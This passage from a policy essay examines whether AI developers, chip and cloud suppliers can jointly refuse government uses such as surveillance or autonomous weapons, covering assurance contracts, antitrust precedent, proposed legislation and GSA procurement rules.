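In the example of the $200 million contract, three suppliers earn about $7 million each and a sole supplier earns $140 million. Suppose four of the five firms each value stopping the use at $150 million and the fifth doesn't care. The four can safely sign, because they give up nothing unless the use stops. The fifth would lose its $7 million if everyone signed, so it stays out and the pledge lapses.

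The organisers might then lower the threshold to four signatures. The pledge would bind the four firms that care, but the use would continue. Staying out would become far more profitable, because the fifth firm would earn $140 million as the only supplier.

A foundation could instead pay the fifth firm $10 million to sign, but the government could offer more. Signatories can also change their minds. If one firm's new owners valued stopping the use at only $100 million, they would gain $40 million by breaking the pledge, so the contract would need a penalty larger than that. Assurance contracts therefore work best among firms that share a goal but don't trust each other.

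### What US antitrust law allows

An assurance contract among developers would also be an agreement among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawyers call an agreement not to deal with someone a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others by their overall effect on competition.

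In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal, even though it targeted a government and the lawyers argued that low fees denied defendants their constitutional right to adequate lawyers.

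The Court had treated a civil-rights boycott differently in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county had refused to shop at white-owned businesses until officials and merchants met their demands for equal treatment. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott. Its participants were seeking equal rights, not higher prices for something they sold.

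Developers who jointly refused to build surveillance tools would resemble both groups. They compete with one another, as the lawyers did, but they would be giving up revenue for a political aim. A safety argument might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

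A narrow pledge that left prices alone would be easier to defend, but its legality would remain uncertain until a court ruled. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, so the government that wanted the AI would also decide whether to prosecute. The government could also seek triple damages for its own losses as a customer. Congress could exempt such pledges from antitrust law, but if it disliked the use enough to do that, it could ban the use instead.

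Developers have safer options. Each may decide independently whom to serve, even if it knows what its competitors have decided. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within four days of each other, and there is no public evidence that they agreed to act together. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, because courts generally protect joint lobbying as a form of petitioning the government.

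### Refusal by chip and cloud companies

A few companies make the equipment that all AI developers need. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. If one of these companies refused, the willing developer's model would be less likely to be good enough, and the government would be less likely to get it in time. This refusal would also be easier to arrange than one by all the other developers, because only one company would have to agree.

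However, a chip maker knows even less than a developer about what customers do with its products. A cloud company knows more, but, as Microsoft found, it may not know what its customers store or why. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have also agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified networks.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose the ministry wants to scan ten million messages a day, each 50 tokens long, or 500 million tokens in total. A server that processes 5,000 tokens a second can handle 432 million a day, so two servers would be enough. A government that already owned two such servers could keep scanning for years after its chip supplier refused to sell it more. The supplier's refusal would do much more to delay a government that wanted to train its own frontier model.

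As with the execution drugs, a foreign law could make such a refusal hold. If the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports, the company's managers couldn't change their minds for money. But restrictions that broad would also hurt hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, so few governments would impose them over one military use.

### Laws that forbid the use

A law that bans a use of AI, regardless of who supplies the model, narrows every contract for "all lawful uses". If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, xAI's agreement to allow any lawful use would no longer cover that surveillance, and the Pentagon's own engineers would also have to obey the ban.

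Democrats introduced several bills after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. The bill would write something close to Anthropic's two limits into law.

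Representative Sam Liccardo wanted to protect technology companies that restrict how customers use their products in order to keep Americans safe. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped federal agencies from punishing a company for such restrictions. It failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). The amendment could have reduced the number of willing suppliers by making refusal less risky, but one determined seller would still have been enough to defeat a joint refusal.

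A milder proposal got further in June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence authorization bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

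The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon already uses in its directive on autonomous weapons without clearly defining it. The draft adds that people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

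These rules regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, and the Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under Anthropic's ban, Claude could not choose which missile launchers a drone destroys. The draft would apparently allow this if officers could watch the drone and stop it, although a drone that lost its connection might break the rules. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills, so it would do less about the practice that worried Anthropic most.

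Even so, putting existing policy into a statute would make it harder to change, because the Pentagon can revise its directive without a vote in Congress. In May its technology chief, Emil Michael, told a Senate hearing that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him citing new threats and lessons from Iran. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on law and Pentagon policy, so a change in policy could loosen it unless the contract fixes which version applies.

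The bill's future is uncertain. The Senate voted on 14 July not to begin debate on its version, and the House passed a separate version on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats voted against beginning the Senate debate and that their leader cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget. A dispute unrelated to AI is therefore delaying the AI rules, which Democrats largely wrote.

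By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two versions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so the rules could return in a stronger form. President Trump could still veto them.

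A statute can also fail after it passes. The agency may secretly interpret it narrowly, or outsiders may be unable to show that officials broke it. The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Legislators can change their minds, too. Virginia effectively banned facial recognition by local police in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and loosened the ban within two years.

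### Purchasing rules that make refusal harder

Governments can also write rules that discourage suppliers from refusing. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed such a rule in March 2026, about a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The proposal, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

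The draft went beyond the licence. It said that the system "must not refuse" to produce an answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have to retrain its model. The clause would have overridden the supplier's usage policy and made an integrator responsible for the developer's compliance. But the draft would still have let the supplier and the agency negotiate limits in the licence terms for an individual order.

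A rule like this makes refusing one use much more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from harmless government work and could earn another $40 million from a surveillance tool. Refusing only the tool would cost it $40 million, but if every contract must allow any lawful use, it would have to give up all $140 million. Some developers would agree to supply the tool, while others might leave the government market and stop providing it with translation and paperwork services.

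The draft also banned foreign AI systems and components. This could have accidentally strengthened refusals by ruling out the Chinese open-weight models that an agency might otherwise have used when American developers refused.

GSA dropped both demands after industry objected. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the revised version of 17 June limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract and removed the ban on refusals based on the supplier's policies. The suppliers' joint objection through public comments, which antitrust law allows, did more to protect their right to refuse than any pledge among them has.

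GSA issued a further revision on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October through a "class deviation". This is a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that lets GSA use the clause before completing formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule after another round of public comment. The article describes several concessions to industry and does not report that GSA restored the two dropped demands.

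The new clause still overrides suppliers' commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A developer that objects to a use should therefore address it in the contract's scope of work rather than rely on its general usage policy. The clause also requires suppliers to report changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails, so GSA doesn't treat every restriction on a model as an obstacle.

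In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, predicted that the scaled-back clause would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but worried that an administration with a political agenda could interpret its "objectivity" requirement broadly. GSA's retreat also left in place Hegseth's "any lawful use" order for the Pentagon's AI contracts.

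### Whether suppliers should have this power

Anyone who wants to strengthen joint refusal has to explain why a few companies should be able to deny an elected government something the law allows. Unlike a president or a legislature, the chief executives of AI developers can't be voted out. If five developers could jointly stop mass surveillance, they could also jointly stop cyber defence, or withhold their models until a government cut their taxes.

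The refusal to supply execution drugs shows why this worries people who disagree with the refusers. Elected legislatures had authorised capital punishment, and companies and officials in Europe obstructed it. During a 2015 Supreme Court argument about midazolam, Justice Samuel Alito described the campaign as a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". The refusals also led some states to use less reliable drugs and hide their sources, which may have made executions more painful and harder to scrutinise.

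Defenders of joint refusal can reply that no company owes the government its labour just because a use is legal. The legislature can pass a law to compel supply, which its members then have to defend in public. This reply works well for companies that decide separately, but less well for a binding pledge that fines a company for changing its mind. Such a pledge also takes away the freedom of a supplier that has come to agree with the government.

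The strength of the argument from elections also depends on how a government uses the AI. The argument is weaker when a government secretly reads the messages of journalists and opposition politicians, because this can undermine the elections that give it authority. It is weaker still for an interior ministry that answers to no voters. The argument is stronger for choosing targets in a declared war, because the legislature can debate the war and cut off its funding.

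A pledge could expire when the legislature decides the question. Microsoft made roughly this kind of pledge in June 2020, when it promised not to sell facial recognition to police until Congress passed a national law on it. Five years later Congress had not passed one, and police were still buying the technology from other companies.
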